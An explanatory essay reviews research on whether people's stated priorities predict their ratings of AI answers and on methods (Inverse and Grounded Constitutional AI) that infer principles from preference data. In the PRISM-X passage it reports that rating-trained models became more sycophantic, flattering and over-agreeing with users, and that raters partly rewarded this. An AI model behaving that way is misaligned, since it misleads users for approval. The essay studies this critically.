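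These requests did correspond to ratings. For each conversation, the researchers took the share of the participant's other conversations in which they had asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which they had asked for longer ones. When this difference was one standard deviation higher, the reward for length was 0.78 points lower. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, which would cancel the average reward of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because few people are anywhere near that extreme. The association held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations, and also when they added the seven stated priorities to the analysis. The relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length.

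However, a request for a shorter answer showed no clear association with the weight on length in the same conversation. This may be because people complain about length when the answer they have just ranked first happens to be long, which would hide the effect. Chen and colleagues do not determine the cause.

By contrast, when people gave reasons for a particular choice, the more important they said an attribute had been, the higher they tended to rate the chosen answer on it. These reasons had an association of 0.55 with perceptions, but only 0.03 with the matching text proxy and 0.05 with length. A reason about one attribute was also only weakly related to perceptions of the other six. But participants rated their perceptions and reasons one after the other, on sliders with nearly the same wording, so some of the agreement may come from the questionnaire.

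Chen and colleagues draw on two lines of psychological research into this kind of pattern. In the "lens model", which goes back to a 1955 paper by Kenneth Hammond, people can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from visible cues. Someone may see a long answer with a numbered list, conclude that it is informative, and say so without mentioning the length or the list. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to what causes their judgements. When asked, people offer a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and they are right only when that theory happens to be correct. "I chose it because it was informative" can therefore be an honest and accurate report of someone's impression but a poor guide to which property of the text caused it. Developers can ask raters what they perceived, but to learn what raters reward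 in the text, they also need to analyse the text.

### Why the match is weak

Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the weak match between stated priorities and ratings, and their data are stronger evidence against some than others.

Stated priorities match ratings more closely once the attributes are measured by other people's perceptions, and people's requests about length correspond to how they rate long answers. These findings weaken the idea that people have little insight into their own preferences, which would predict a weak match however the attributes are measured. They don't refute it, because a proper test would compare each person's stated priorities with a reliable estimate of what that same person rewards. PRISM has too few conversations per person to provide one, with a median of six. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations at random and estimated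 the weights separately in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02.

Given the test with mismatched attributes, general quality explains little of the result, but averaging is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model's reputation for factuality pools many people's judgements, so individual quirks cancel out, whereas the weighted composites predicted perceptions poorly (correlations of 0.01 to 0.12). Perceptions might match priorities better partly because they are less noisy. The averages also cover only winning answers, so a weak model's reputation is based on the times it did well.

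The mismatch between proxies and perceptions has the most direct support, since most of the proxies barely relate to what participants perceived. The study can't determine how much of the mismatch is due to these particular proxies. An independent rater who checked each answer's facts would measure factuality far better than a count of numbers does, and by that measure, people who prioritise factuality might reward it quite strongly.

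What people valued also depended on the type of conversation. Length added 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and similarity to the prompt added 1.43 fewer. A single slider can't express a preference that changes with the subject. But context doesn't fully explain these preferences, because people still differed in how they weighted length after Chen and colleagues had allowed for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt.

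An experiment could separate these explanations better. Chen and colleagues suggest varying attributes and concrete properties independently across similar prompts, and asking people about both beforehand. PRISM did not control how the models' answers varied, so the longer ones may have differed in many other ways.

### Predicting one person's choices

A company that personalises its assistant will want to know whether someone's priorities help predict which answer they will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations. Their baseline was a pooled model, which used the same feature weights for everyone and correctly ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs of answers. They then added various kinds of personal information.

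| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the person's other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Stated priorities, with perceptions of the models | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
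| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |

The largest gain, 0.13 points, amounts to one extra correct pair in about 770. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that used no personal information gained 1.11 points, or one pair in about 90. (Personal weights did make the predicted scores slightly more accurate, without improving the order.)

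People may still want different things. In a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from differences between their conversations, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both in units of a person's own spread of ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, roughly 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things equal. But it is very hard to tell who those people are from six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues simulated data with differences of this size, the two halves of a person's conversations agreed almost as poorly as in the real data.

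*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices per person. Sixty readers completed a survey about their reading habits and tastes, including how important they found twelve qualities such as "original style" or "rich characters". Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary texts, most of them written by people. Three readers judged each set of 100 pairs, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model trained to predict the majority's choices. Adding the survey answers to a reader's own choices did not reliably improve the predictions, and Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited use.

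The 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the round with the best score on the test itself, which had only ten pairs. If the ten rounds were independent, a model that guessed at random would score about 74% this way. The rounds aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. The majority model and the models that used survey answers faced about 200 pairs at a time, so luck could raise their scores much less. The comparison favours the personal models, so the evidence against stated preferences is weaker than it first looks.

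*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, tested personalisation on the people it was meant for by bringing back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% since 2023, but 92% agreed that their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but participants could also edit the descriptions, and although nearly half did, their edits were small on average. Changes of mind are therefore probably not the main reason why priorities and ratings diverge.

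The participants then talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues had trained one version on everyone's PRISM ratings and another on those ratings plus the participant's own. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was the original model. After one answer from each, participants chose the individually trained version 31.8% of the time, the version trained only on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with the written description 17.7%. After full conversations, the individually trained version scored about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled version, which fits the small gains Chen and colleagues found.

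The poor result for the written description is weaker evidence about stated preferences than it seems. Half the participants got a version that described only their demographics. The version with a description also gave the shortest answers, and most of its disadvantage in choices and rankings disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. The models were also small, and Kirk and colleagues expect descriptions to work better with stronger ones.

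There is also a limit to how well any method could do, because people don't always agree with themselves. The model to which a participant gave the highest rating was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though they gave both judgements about the same conversations. When GPT-4o read those conversations along with the participant's profile, which included their stated wishes, it picked their favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% for a random guess. (Kirk and colleagues report no run without the profile, so it isn't clear how much the stated wishes contributed.)

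Participants sometimes gave higher ratings to qualities that a developer would not want to encourage. An automatic grader judged the models trained on ratings more specific than the others, but also more sycophantic (they flattered users and agreed with them too readily). Among answers of the same length, participants gave higher scores to the more specific ones and, to a lesser degree, to the more sycophantic ones.

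## Inferring principles from choices

Chen and colleagues chose their twelve features themselves, so their results could not include a property they hadn't thought of. Alternatively, a language model can read pairs of responses, suggest in ordinary language why the rater might have preferred one, and check which suggestions also fit other choices. Findeis and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this and call the problem it addresses Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI).

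### The problem and the algorithm

Findeis and colleagues treat ICAI as a compression problem. They want a constitution that is short enough to read but still lets a judge model reproduce the raters' choices. In symbols, they look for

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate constitution, $|c|$ is the number of principles in it, and $n$ is the largest number allowed. The original choices are $p_o$, and $p_M(c)$ are the choices the judge model $M$ makes on the same pairs when its prompt contains $c$. Agreement is the constitution's reconstruction accuracy, and "arg max" selects the constitution with the highest agreement.

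Because $M$ appears in the formula, the best constitution depends on the judge. A constitution is good if it leads this particular model to the right choices, even if a human reader would interpret the words differently. Nobody can try every possible list of English sentences, so the algorithm searches for a good constitution without a guarantee of finding the best one. It has five steps.

1. Generate. A language model sees one comparison, including the rater's choice, and proposes rules of at most ten words that could explain it. It does this with two prompts by default, because a single prompt produced too little variety. One of the two asks for rules that favour a bad trait, on the pretext that the rater was looking for bad responses.
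2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar rules.
3. Subsample. The algorithm keeps one rule from each cluster, chosen at random, and so removes most near-duplicates.
4. Test. A language model reads each comparison without the rater's choice, along with several of the remaining rules. For each rule it votes for one of the responses or marks the rule as not applicable.
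5. Filter. The algorithm drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices, and by default it also drops those with a coverage below 10%. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

To apply the finished constitution, a judge model receives the whole list of rules and a pair of responses. It is prompted to follow the rules where they apply and to choose a response at random where they don't. If two rules conflict, the judge has to decide which to follow.

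The ranking in the last step strongly influences the resulting constitution. Suppose the algorithm tests three principles on 100 comparisons.

| Principle | Applies to | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 70% |
| Q | 12 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 92% |
| R | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% |

P comes first although Q is much more accurate. R drops out without having made a mistake, because it applies to fewer than ten comparisons. The ranking favours breadth over accuracy, as one can see by writing the net score in terms of coverage $v$ and accuracy $a$ on $N$ comparisons:

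$$\text{correct} - \text{incorrect} = N\,v\,(2a - 1)$$

A principle that applied to all 100 comparisons and was right on only 60 would score 20 and beat P.

This is a reasonable way to compare single principles. A judge that used only one principle, and guessed wherever it didn't apply, would on average get 58 comparisons right with P, 55 with Q and 54 with R. R may also have been right on all eight of its comparisons by chance, since a principle that guesses would do this once in 256 attempts on average, and the algorithm may test hundreds of principles. Still, the threshold can remove principles that matter. "Choose the response that tells the user to call an ambulance" will apply to very few comparisons in most datasets, even if raters follow it consistently.

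The argument for the net score is weaker when the constitution contains several principles, because the algorithm scores each one alone. A reworded copy of P with a net score of 15 would rank above Q and add nothing, while Q might correct some of P's twelve mistakes. Clustering catches copies with similar wording, but differently worded principles can also favour the same responses. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) avoid this redundancy by adding one principle at a time, choosing the one that most improves the whole list's majority vote on the training data.

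### Recovering known rules

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial data whose rules they knew. They made three datasets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout. For comparison, they used the same model as a "default judge", asking it to pick the better response without a constitution.

One dataset followed rules about which neither people nor models should have strong views, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The default judge agreed with 38% of the choices, and the judge with a constitution agreed with 87%. Another dataset favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers. The default judge agreed with all of these choices, and adding a constitution lowered agreement to 92%. With every choice in that dataset reversed, agreement was 0% by default and 84% with a constitution. All these figures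 come from the same 30 pairs that the algorithm had learned from, so they show that it can recover simple rules but not how well the rules would work on new pairs.

Findeis and colleagues describe the third rule of the first dataset as a preference for green over blue, but their best constitution for that dataset favours blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 choices. It could not have matched that many if the ten colour comparisons had favoured green, so presumably the choices favoured blue and the paper misstates the rule.

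Agreement on this kind of data also rose with the number of principles, from 52% with one to 75% with three and 87% with five. Using ten raised it only to 90%, so the researchers used five for most of their experiments.

### Testing on choices the judge already agrees with

Findeis and colleagues ran a harder test on real people's choices from AlpacaEval, using the majority choice of the four raters on each item. In each of six runs, they inferred a constitution from 65 comparisons and tested it on 65 others. They also repeated the experiment with every choice reversed, and ran a larger experiment with 324 comparisons for inference and 324 for testing. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions for both judges in the smaller experiments.

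| Choices | Judge | Test comparisons | Default judge | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 324 | 33.8% | 61.5% |

On the original choices, GPT-4o scored 68.5% with a constitution, four points lower than without one. Its training probably gave it much the same preferences as the raters, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the constitution made it focus on a few short rules and neglect subtler considerations. When a judge already shares the raters' preferences, their choices are a poor test of a constitution, because the judge can score well without using it.

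For example, the best-scoring constitution for the original choices begins with "Select the response that includes redundant information". When the researchers later tested a nearly identical rule on all 648 AlpacaEval comparisons, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it applied to about 47 of them and was right on about 21. So a rule that did no better than chance had ranked first based on 65 comparisons, and the constitution containing it still did well on unseen data. The judge's own preferences probably explain much of that performance.

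Reversing the choices removes that advantage, since the judge's own preferences now lower its agreement with the data. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 27% to 66% in the smaller experiment and from 34% to 61% in the larger one, so a constitution can override what the judge would otherwise prefer. The increase is weaker evidence that the individual principles are correct. Someone who knew only that the choices were reversed could flip every verdict of the default judge and score 72% in the smaller experiment, better than the constitution did, though Findeis and colleagues point out that this only works if one knows about the reversal in advance. They also suggest that a few rules opposed to the model's preferences may give it an "opposite persona", which then picks the worse response even where none of the rules applies. A constitution for the reversed data that includes "Select the response that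 contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" could easily have this effect.

A list's usefulness also depends on the model using it. Constitutions that worked for GPT-4o on the reversed choices barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. The best of these constitutions also helped two Anthropic models. Claude 3 Opus rose from its default of 24% to 59%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%, while GPT-4o reached 70% with the same text.

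Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Without the testing and filtering steps, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices and from 87% to 52% on the artificial data about neutral topics. A language model's explanation of a single choice is evidently unreliable for predicting other choices until it has been tested on them. Leaving near-duplicate principles in the list had mixed effects, but it raised agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval choices to 70%. The researchers think repetition may help overcome a judge's strong bias in the other direction.

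Clifford and colleagues later tested the original method of generating principles on a wider range of real data from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. They used six language models and up to 30 principles in each constitution. Average agreement was 64.5% on comparisons the algorithm had not seen. That is decent given how often raters disagree with each other, but the AlpacaEval experiments show why it should be compared with a default judge's score. When the choices are real and unreversed, much of a score in the sixties could come from the model that applies the principles.

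### Two people and two groups

A short list of principles might also describe what one person likes. Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users with differing preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and one with nine, and inferred three principles for each. They had too few choices to set some aside for testing, so they measured agreement on the same choices they had used to infer the principles.

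The constitutions agreed with their own users 93% and 94% of the time on average. But the default judge already matched 10 of one user's 12 choices and 8 of the other's 9, so the constitutions gained about one comparison for the first user and half a comparison for the second. Some of the principles are also too narrow to describe a person's taste. One is to choose the response that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", and another is to choose the response that gives context about the word "plagiarism". The researchers had instructed the model to propose specific rules in this experiment to bring out individual differences, but with so few choices, a rule this specific may reflect only one comparison.

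For PRISM, the researchers looked at people born in one region, who ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and people born in another, who ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. They took 30 comparisons in which the first group had preferred Mistral-7b, and 80 in which the second group had preferred another model to Llama-2-7b. Here too they tested each constitution on the comparisons used to produce it.

| Comparisons | Default judge | Group's own constitution | Other group's constitution |
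|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b preferred (30) | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7b rejected (80) | 57% | 61% | 38% |

The constitutions for the first group repeatedly favored concise answers, while those for the second often favored more detailed ones. This is a plausible explanation of the rankings, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a separate test. If 20 rules gave random answers on all 30 comparisons, the best of them would still get about two-thirds right on average.

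The selection of comparisons causes another problem. Mistral-7b won all 30 comparisons in the first set, so any trait that distinguishes its answers from its rivals' would predict the choices, whether or not anyone cared about that trait. A stronger test would check whether the same group still chose the shorter answer in comparisons between other models.

Findeis and colleagues used separate test data in an experiment on extending a small set of judgements to a larger one. They inferred constitutions for helpfulness from 100 choices of the more helpful response and constitutions for harmlessness from 100 choices of the less harmful one, then tested each kind on 1,000 new comparisons. Each kind beat the default judge on its own type of data but did not transfer well to the other. The difference was clear from the text, since every constitution for harmlessness included a principle against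 promoting illegal activity.

### An audit of biases

Preference data can also contain patterns that a developer wouldn't want a model to learn. To look for them, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate and test 400 candidate principles on 1,000 comparisons, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They then hand-picked the principles that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons: 7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. In these selected results, the first figure is accuracy and the second is coverage.

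| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% / 80% | 57% / 97% | 58% / 97% |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% / 12% | 62% / 46% | 72% / 18% |
| contains redundant information | 45% / 7% | 40% / 13% | 35% / 3% |
| feels more casual and friendly | 44% / 67% | 43% / 61% | 41% / 75% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% / 11% | 57% / 11% | 49% / 31% |
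| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% / 2% | 41% / 10% | 58% / 46% |

An accuracy below 50% means that raters tended to choose the other response. The rule about numbered lists has the highest accuracy in every dataset, but on PRISM it applies to fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The rule about length is less accurate but applies to nearly all of them. Despite its lower accuracy, length is ahead of lists on the net score from the algorithm's last step on PRISM, with 15 against 8 per 100 comparisons, and on the Arena, with 14 against 11. Lists are ahead on AlpacaEval, with 6 against 4.

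The data don't support the idea that people enjoy long-winded answers, although the wording of the length rule suggests it. PRISM's answers were mostly short, so they can't have been "overly lengthy" in 97% of the comparisons. The testing prompt required the model to vote on every rule even when unsure, and the model probably voted for the longer response. Raters in all three datasets tended to choose against a rule about redundant information, although it seldom applied. People therefore seem to prefer longer answers mostly for something those answers contain.

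Raters also tended to choose the response that the judge found less casual and friendly. The rater in the bread example, who picked the friendlier answer, would have gone against this average. The audit can't show whether people object to friendliness itself, because the friendlier answers may also have been shorter or less detailed.

The rule of choosing the more neutral response tended to match people's choices in PRISM and contradict them on the Arena. It applied to nearly half the comparisons in PRISM, where the researchers had asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects, and to a tenth of those on the Arena. A developer who inferred a principle about neutrality from one dataset could easily make a model worse for users of the other.

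The evidence of a preference for one-sided answers is less consistent. On AlpacaEval, the rule about a definitive stance applied to only about 70 comparisons and matched the raters' choice in 41 of them, which could easily be luck. The Arena result is more solid, covering nearly 600 comparisons. Findeis and colleagues caution that raters may have been reacting against models that hedge too much, in which case their choices would be reasonable.

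The researchers found no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities in the constitutions they generated. They warn that the data may still contain such biases, because their algorithm favours principles that apply broadly and could miss a bias that affects only a small part of the data. If the algorithm finds a bias, a developer could remove or rebalance the comparisons that support it, or edit the constitution and use it to generate new preferences.

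### Why agreement doesn't reveal the raters' reasons

Findeis and colleagues state that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. Clifford and colleagues found that, given the same data, different language models can infer constitutions that differ considerably in meaning but reconstruct the choices about equally well. Accuracy therefore can't show which of these constitutions, if any, contains the raters' reasons.

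The true reason may also be missing from every list. The algorithm can only select from what a language model proposes after reading two responses, and the rater's reason may depend on something that isn't in the text. If a rater rejected an answer because it contradicted their own experience, the model will propose something visible instead, such as tone or length. The algorithm will keep that proposal if it happens to fit enough other comparisons.

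Findeis and colleagues argue that it is useful to know about a principle even if it is undesirable. If "choose the longer response" reproduces the data, a reward model trained on the same data may learn to favour length, whatever the raters intended. This seems right, and it makes ICAI more useful for predicting what a model might learn than for explaining people's choices. The distinction matters most when ICAI is applied to demographic groups. The researchers worry that someone could choose the least flattering of several equally accurate explanations and present it as what a group values, and their software shows a warning whenever it produces a constitution.

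### Better candidate principles

Since the later steps only select among the candidates, a constitution can't be better than what the first step produces. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the original algorithm and found that many candidates applied only to the comparison they came from. One was to choose the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Because the algorithm picks randomly within each cluster, it could choose a rule like this to represent a group of better ones. Clifford and colleagues also found that many candidates applied to almost no comparisons, and that the broader ones were often too vague to settle a choice. They tested a refinement called ICAI+ that drops weak candidates early and rewrites borderline ones.

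Henneking and Beger proposed two changes. The simpler one asks the model for more general rules and takes the rule nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. The other reorders the steps so that the algorithm groups comparisons before it proposes any rules. It represents each response as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected response's numbers from those of the chosen one. If raters preferred the politer answer in two comparisons, the two differences should be similar. The algorithm computes these differences separately for content, style and sentiment, picks sets of three similar comparisons, and asks the model for rules that explain all three choices.

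Timothy Kostolansky's 2024 MIT thesis, which independently used the name Inverse Constitutional AI, had already clustered preferences before generating principles. Findeis and colleagues were sceptical that more emphasis on clustering would help. When they showed the model five randomly grouped comparisons at a time, agreement rose on two of their test sets, including the reversed AlpacaEval choices, and fell on two others. Random groups may not share a rule, though, and the newer method is designed to find groups that do.

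Henneking and Beger compared the algorithms on three kinds of data. For the first, GPT-4o rewrote harmful responses according to one of five known principles, and the rewritten version counted as the chosen one. The second contained pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection with AI-generated ratings, but only those whose ratings clearly differed. The third contained human choices from Anthropic's harmlessness data. As a control, they also gave the judge an irrelevant constitution with principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

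| Test data | Original algorithm | General rules, nearest the centre | Grouped comparisons | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principles (50 pairs) | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback (500 pairs) | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Human choices (500 pairs) | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

Grouping comparisons improved results most clearly on UltraFeedback, adding five points, but the preferences there are an AI's ratings of responses chosen to differ clearly. On the known principles, the gain from 92% to 94% is a difference of two verdicts out of 100, since the judge saw each of the 50 pairs in both orders. On the human choices, the three algorithms performed about equally, and each beat a list about cats and dogs by only about four points. Henneking and Beger note that the responses in this dataset differ so subtly that people also struggle to guess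 which one the rater chose. They don't report results for a default judge without a constitution, so it isn't clear how much even the UltraFeedback constitution helped.

For the data with known principles, a language model also rated how similar each constitution was to the true one on a scale from 1 to 10. The method with grouped comparisons scored 5.4, the original algorithm 5.0 and the irrelevant constitution 2.2. The true constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the scale is unreliable, but the order is what one would hope for.

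Including numerical ratings in the prompt that generates candidates is a simpler change than the grouping and may be as valuable. When Henneking and Beger did this with UltraFeedback's ratings, the simpler method's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. This is another reason to collect scores as PRISM did, at least for researchers who intend to infer principles later.

The inferred constitutions were less useful as instructions. Henneking and Beger added each of two constitutions to the prompt of a small Llama model and compared its answers to 100 instructions with its answers when the prompt had no constitution. A judge model preferred the answers with a constitution 46.7% of the time for both constitutions, with a standard error of about five points. The constitutions also made the answers shorter, and after a correction for length the results were 52.7% and 48.5%. Neither the original nor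 the corrected results show a clear benefit or harm.

None of these algorithms can infer a rule that depends on the request. Henneking and Beger give the example of raters who want exhaustive answers to coding questions and concise answers to other questions. With data from both kinds of question, an algorithm would have to choose between a rule favoring long answers and a rule favoring short ones, and either would be wrong for part of the data. The rule that fit the more common kind of question would get the higher net score.

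*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, addresses a related problem, which is that one choice may have several reasons behind it. The original algorithm collects explanations in a single pass. In the new version, a language model plays several personas who debate each comparison and offer competing reasons for the choice. The algorithm then derives principles from this larger set of reasons and applies them with either a judge model or a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a fixed series of questions. Kingslin and colleagues tested it on creative tasks, where a rater might weigh originality against coherence. They report that, on average, it predicted choices better than earlier principle-based methods or prompts that simply ask a model to deliberate.

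Debate could help with missing reasons, since a persona who cares about plot will notice things that one who cares about style does not. But it can't establish which of the reasons the rater had, because the model invents the personas and they see only the finished choice. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the resulting constitutions, which is weak evidence about whether people would recognise their own reasons in them. The readers in *LiteraryTaste* hardly agreed with each other, so in this field there may be no common taste for a single constitution to describe. *Beyond Preferences* instead extends the ICAI approach by drawing on reasons that people themselves gave.

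## Adding the reasons people give for their choices

When several principles fit a choice, Findeis and colleagues test which ones also fit other choices. In *Beyond Preferences* (January 2026), Henry Bell and colleagues at Duke University start from the reasons raters wrote for their choices. They argue that a choice alone doesn't show which principle was behind it, because people could make the same choice for unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

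Their example comes from HelpSteer2. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The rater judged the second response slightly better because of its tone, writing that the first came across as "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Without this explanation, a reader might infer the principle "choose the more detailed response", because the second response is also longer and more specific.

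This is good evidence that the choice doesn't determine the principle. An algorithm working from choices could still get this case right, since a language model that read both responses might well propose a rule about dismissiveness. The rater's reason may also not be the only one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added written reasons to the dataset, three to five people judged each pair, so another rater could have preferred the same response for its detail.

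### Contextual and general principles

Bell and colleagues introduced the distinction between contextual and general principles. Contextual principles come from people's reactions to particular responses, and they capture nuances that people would struggle to list in advance. For example, few people would think to ask that an AI not tell them to speak English. General principles, which people hold before seeing any responses, can also cover things that a model hasn't done.

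Contextual principles miss some of what raters care about, because a rater can only react to differences between the responses shown. If both responses are polite, politeness can't affect the choice, and the rater has no reason to mention it, even if they would strongly object to an insult. The better a model already follows a principle, the less often raters mention it. They also seldom mention serious harms that rarely arise in ordinary use.

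*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that several popular training methods struggled to learn people's differing preferences from existing datasets because the candidate responses were too similar. It proposes sampling responses so that including one makes similar ones less likely. That would give raters more varied responses to judge, but few researchers would want to show people seriously harmful responses just to learn that they object.

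Bell and colleagues looked for the blind spot in real data by counting keywords in HelpSteer2's written reasons and in the free-text descriptions of a good AI that PRISM participants wrote before their conversations. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions. The figures were 2.5% and 10.7% for safety, and 3.6% and 25.5% for tone. Only words about directness were more common in HelpSteer2 (14.2%) than in PRISM (8.3%).

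These differences fit the argument, but the way HelpSteer2 was made could also explain much of them. Wang and colleagues report that the dataset excludes unsafe content, so raters had little reason to write about safety. The guidelines also told raters to consider following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority, and did not mention tone or fairness. The percentages also depend on the choice of keywords. Bell and colleagues found words about factuality in 25.1% of HelpSteer2's reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), using a different list of keywords, found words about correctness in 49.4% of the reasons in its own dataset and in an even higher share of those in HelpSteer2.

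### How Grounded Constitutional AI works

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), derives contextual principles from the reasons given in HelpSteer2 and general principles from the descriptions in PRISM. The final constitution contains an equal number of each.

To generate contextual candidates, a language model reads a prompt, two responses and the rater's reason, then rewrites the reason as a more general principle. In one case, a rater preferred a response because it gave a structured plan for explaining a topic. The model turned this reason into two principles, one about providing a clear plan and one about using specific information to reduce confusion.

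For the general candidates, a model splits each PRISM description into separate principles, so the principles still depend on how the model interprets people's words. One participant asked for an AI that is friendly and uplifting, shows nothing vile or unethical, remembers past conversations, and is always respectful. The model produced principles for the first three requests and dropped the last. It may have treated respect as part of friendliness, but people can want one without the other.

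The method then groups similar candidates. For contextual principles, it merges candidates whose meanings are closer than a fixed threshold. The original Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm instead requires the number of groups to be set in advance. Too few groups can put unrelated principles together, and too many can leave duplicates.

Bell and colleagues wanted their general principles to represent groups of people with less common values too, so they used proportionally fair clustering. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, explain the idea with public parks. Suppose a city can build three parks for 90 households: 30 in a spread-out suburb and 30 in each of two dense neighbourhoods that are close together. Minimising the total distance to the nearest park can put two parks in the suburb and leave the dense neighbourhoods to share one. Proportional fairness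 entitles any 30 households, a third of the total, to their own park if some site is closer to all of them than their nearest planned park, so each area gets one.

With $n$ points and $k$ centres, the entitlement belongs to any group of at least $n/k$ points, so nobody has to decide beforehand which groups to protect. An arrangement that satisfies every such group doesn't always exist, but Chen, Fain and colleagues give an algorithm, "greedy capture", that comes close. It draws a circle around every possible centre and expands all the circles at the same rate. When a circle contains $n/k$ unassigned points, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns the points to it. The circles around open centres keep expanding, and the algorithm assigns any further unassigned points they reach to those centres. This guarantees that no other centre would bring every member of an entitled group closer by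 a factor of more than $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4. According to *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026), the factor falls to 2 for ordinary straight-line distances.

In GCAI, the points are candidate principles, and the distance between two points is how much they differ in meaning. Bell and colleagues chose the number of clusters so that each would represent at least three candidates. They don't recommend the technique for contextual principles, because how often a topic appears in HelpSteer2 depends on which prompts the raters happened to receive.

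The guarantee has limits even for general principles. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) notes that the guarantee considers only each point's nearest centre, so a single centre can satisfy a very large group of identical points. This is less of a problem for a constitution than for a political assembly, since a principle doesn't need repeating. But the constitution then doesn't show that far more people asked for that principle than for another.

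Next, a language model summarises the five candidates nearest the middle of each cluster, and GCAI scores the summaries. A judge model applies each contextual principle to the HelpSteer2 comparisons, and the principle's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons where it applies} + 9}$$

The added 9 lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to three comparisons and is right on all of them scores 0.25. One that is right on 85 of 100 scores 0.78, and one that is right on 600 of 1,000 scores 0.59. The original algorithm, which subtracts incorrect votes from correct ones, would rank the last two in the opposite order, giving 70 to the more accurate principle and 200 to the broader one. GCAI therefore favours accuracy over coverage more than the original algorithm does.

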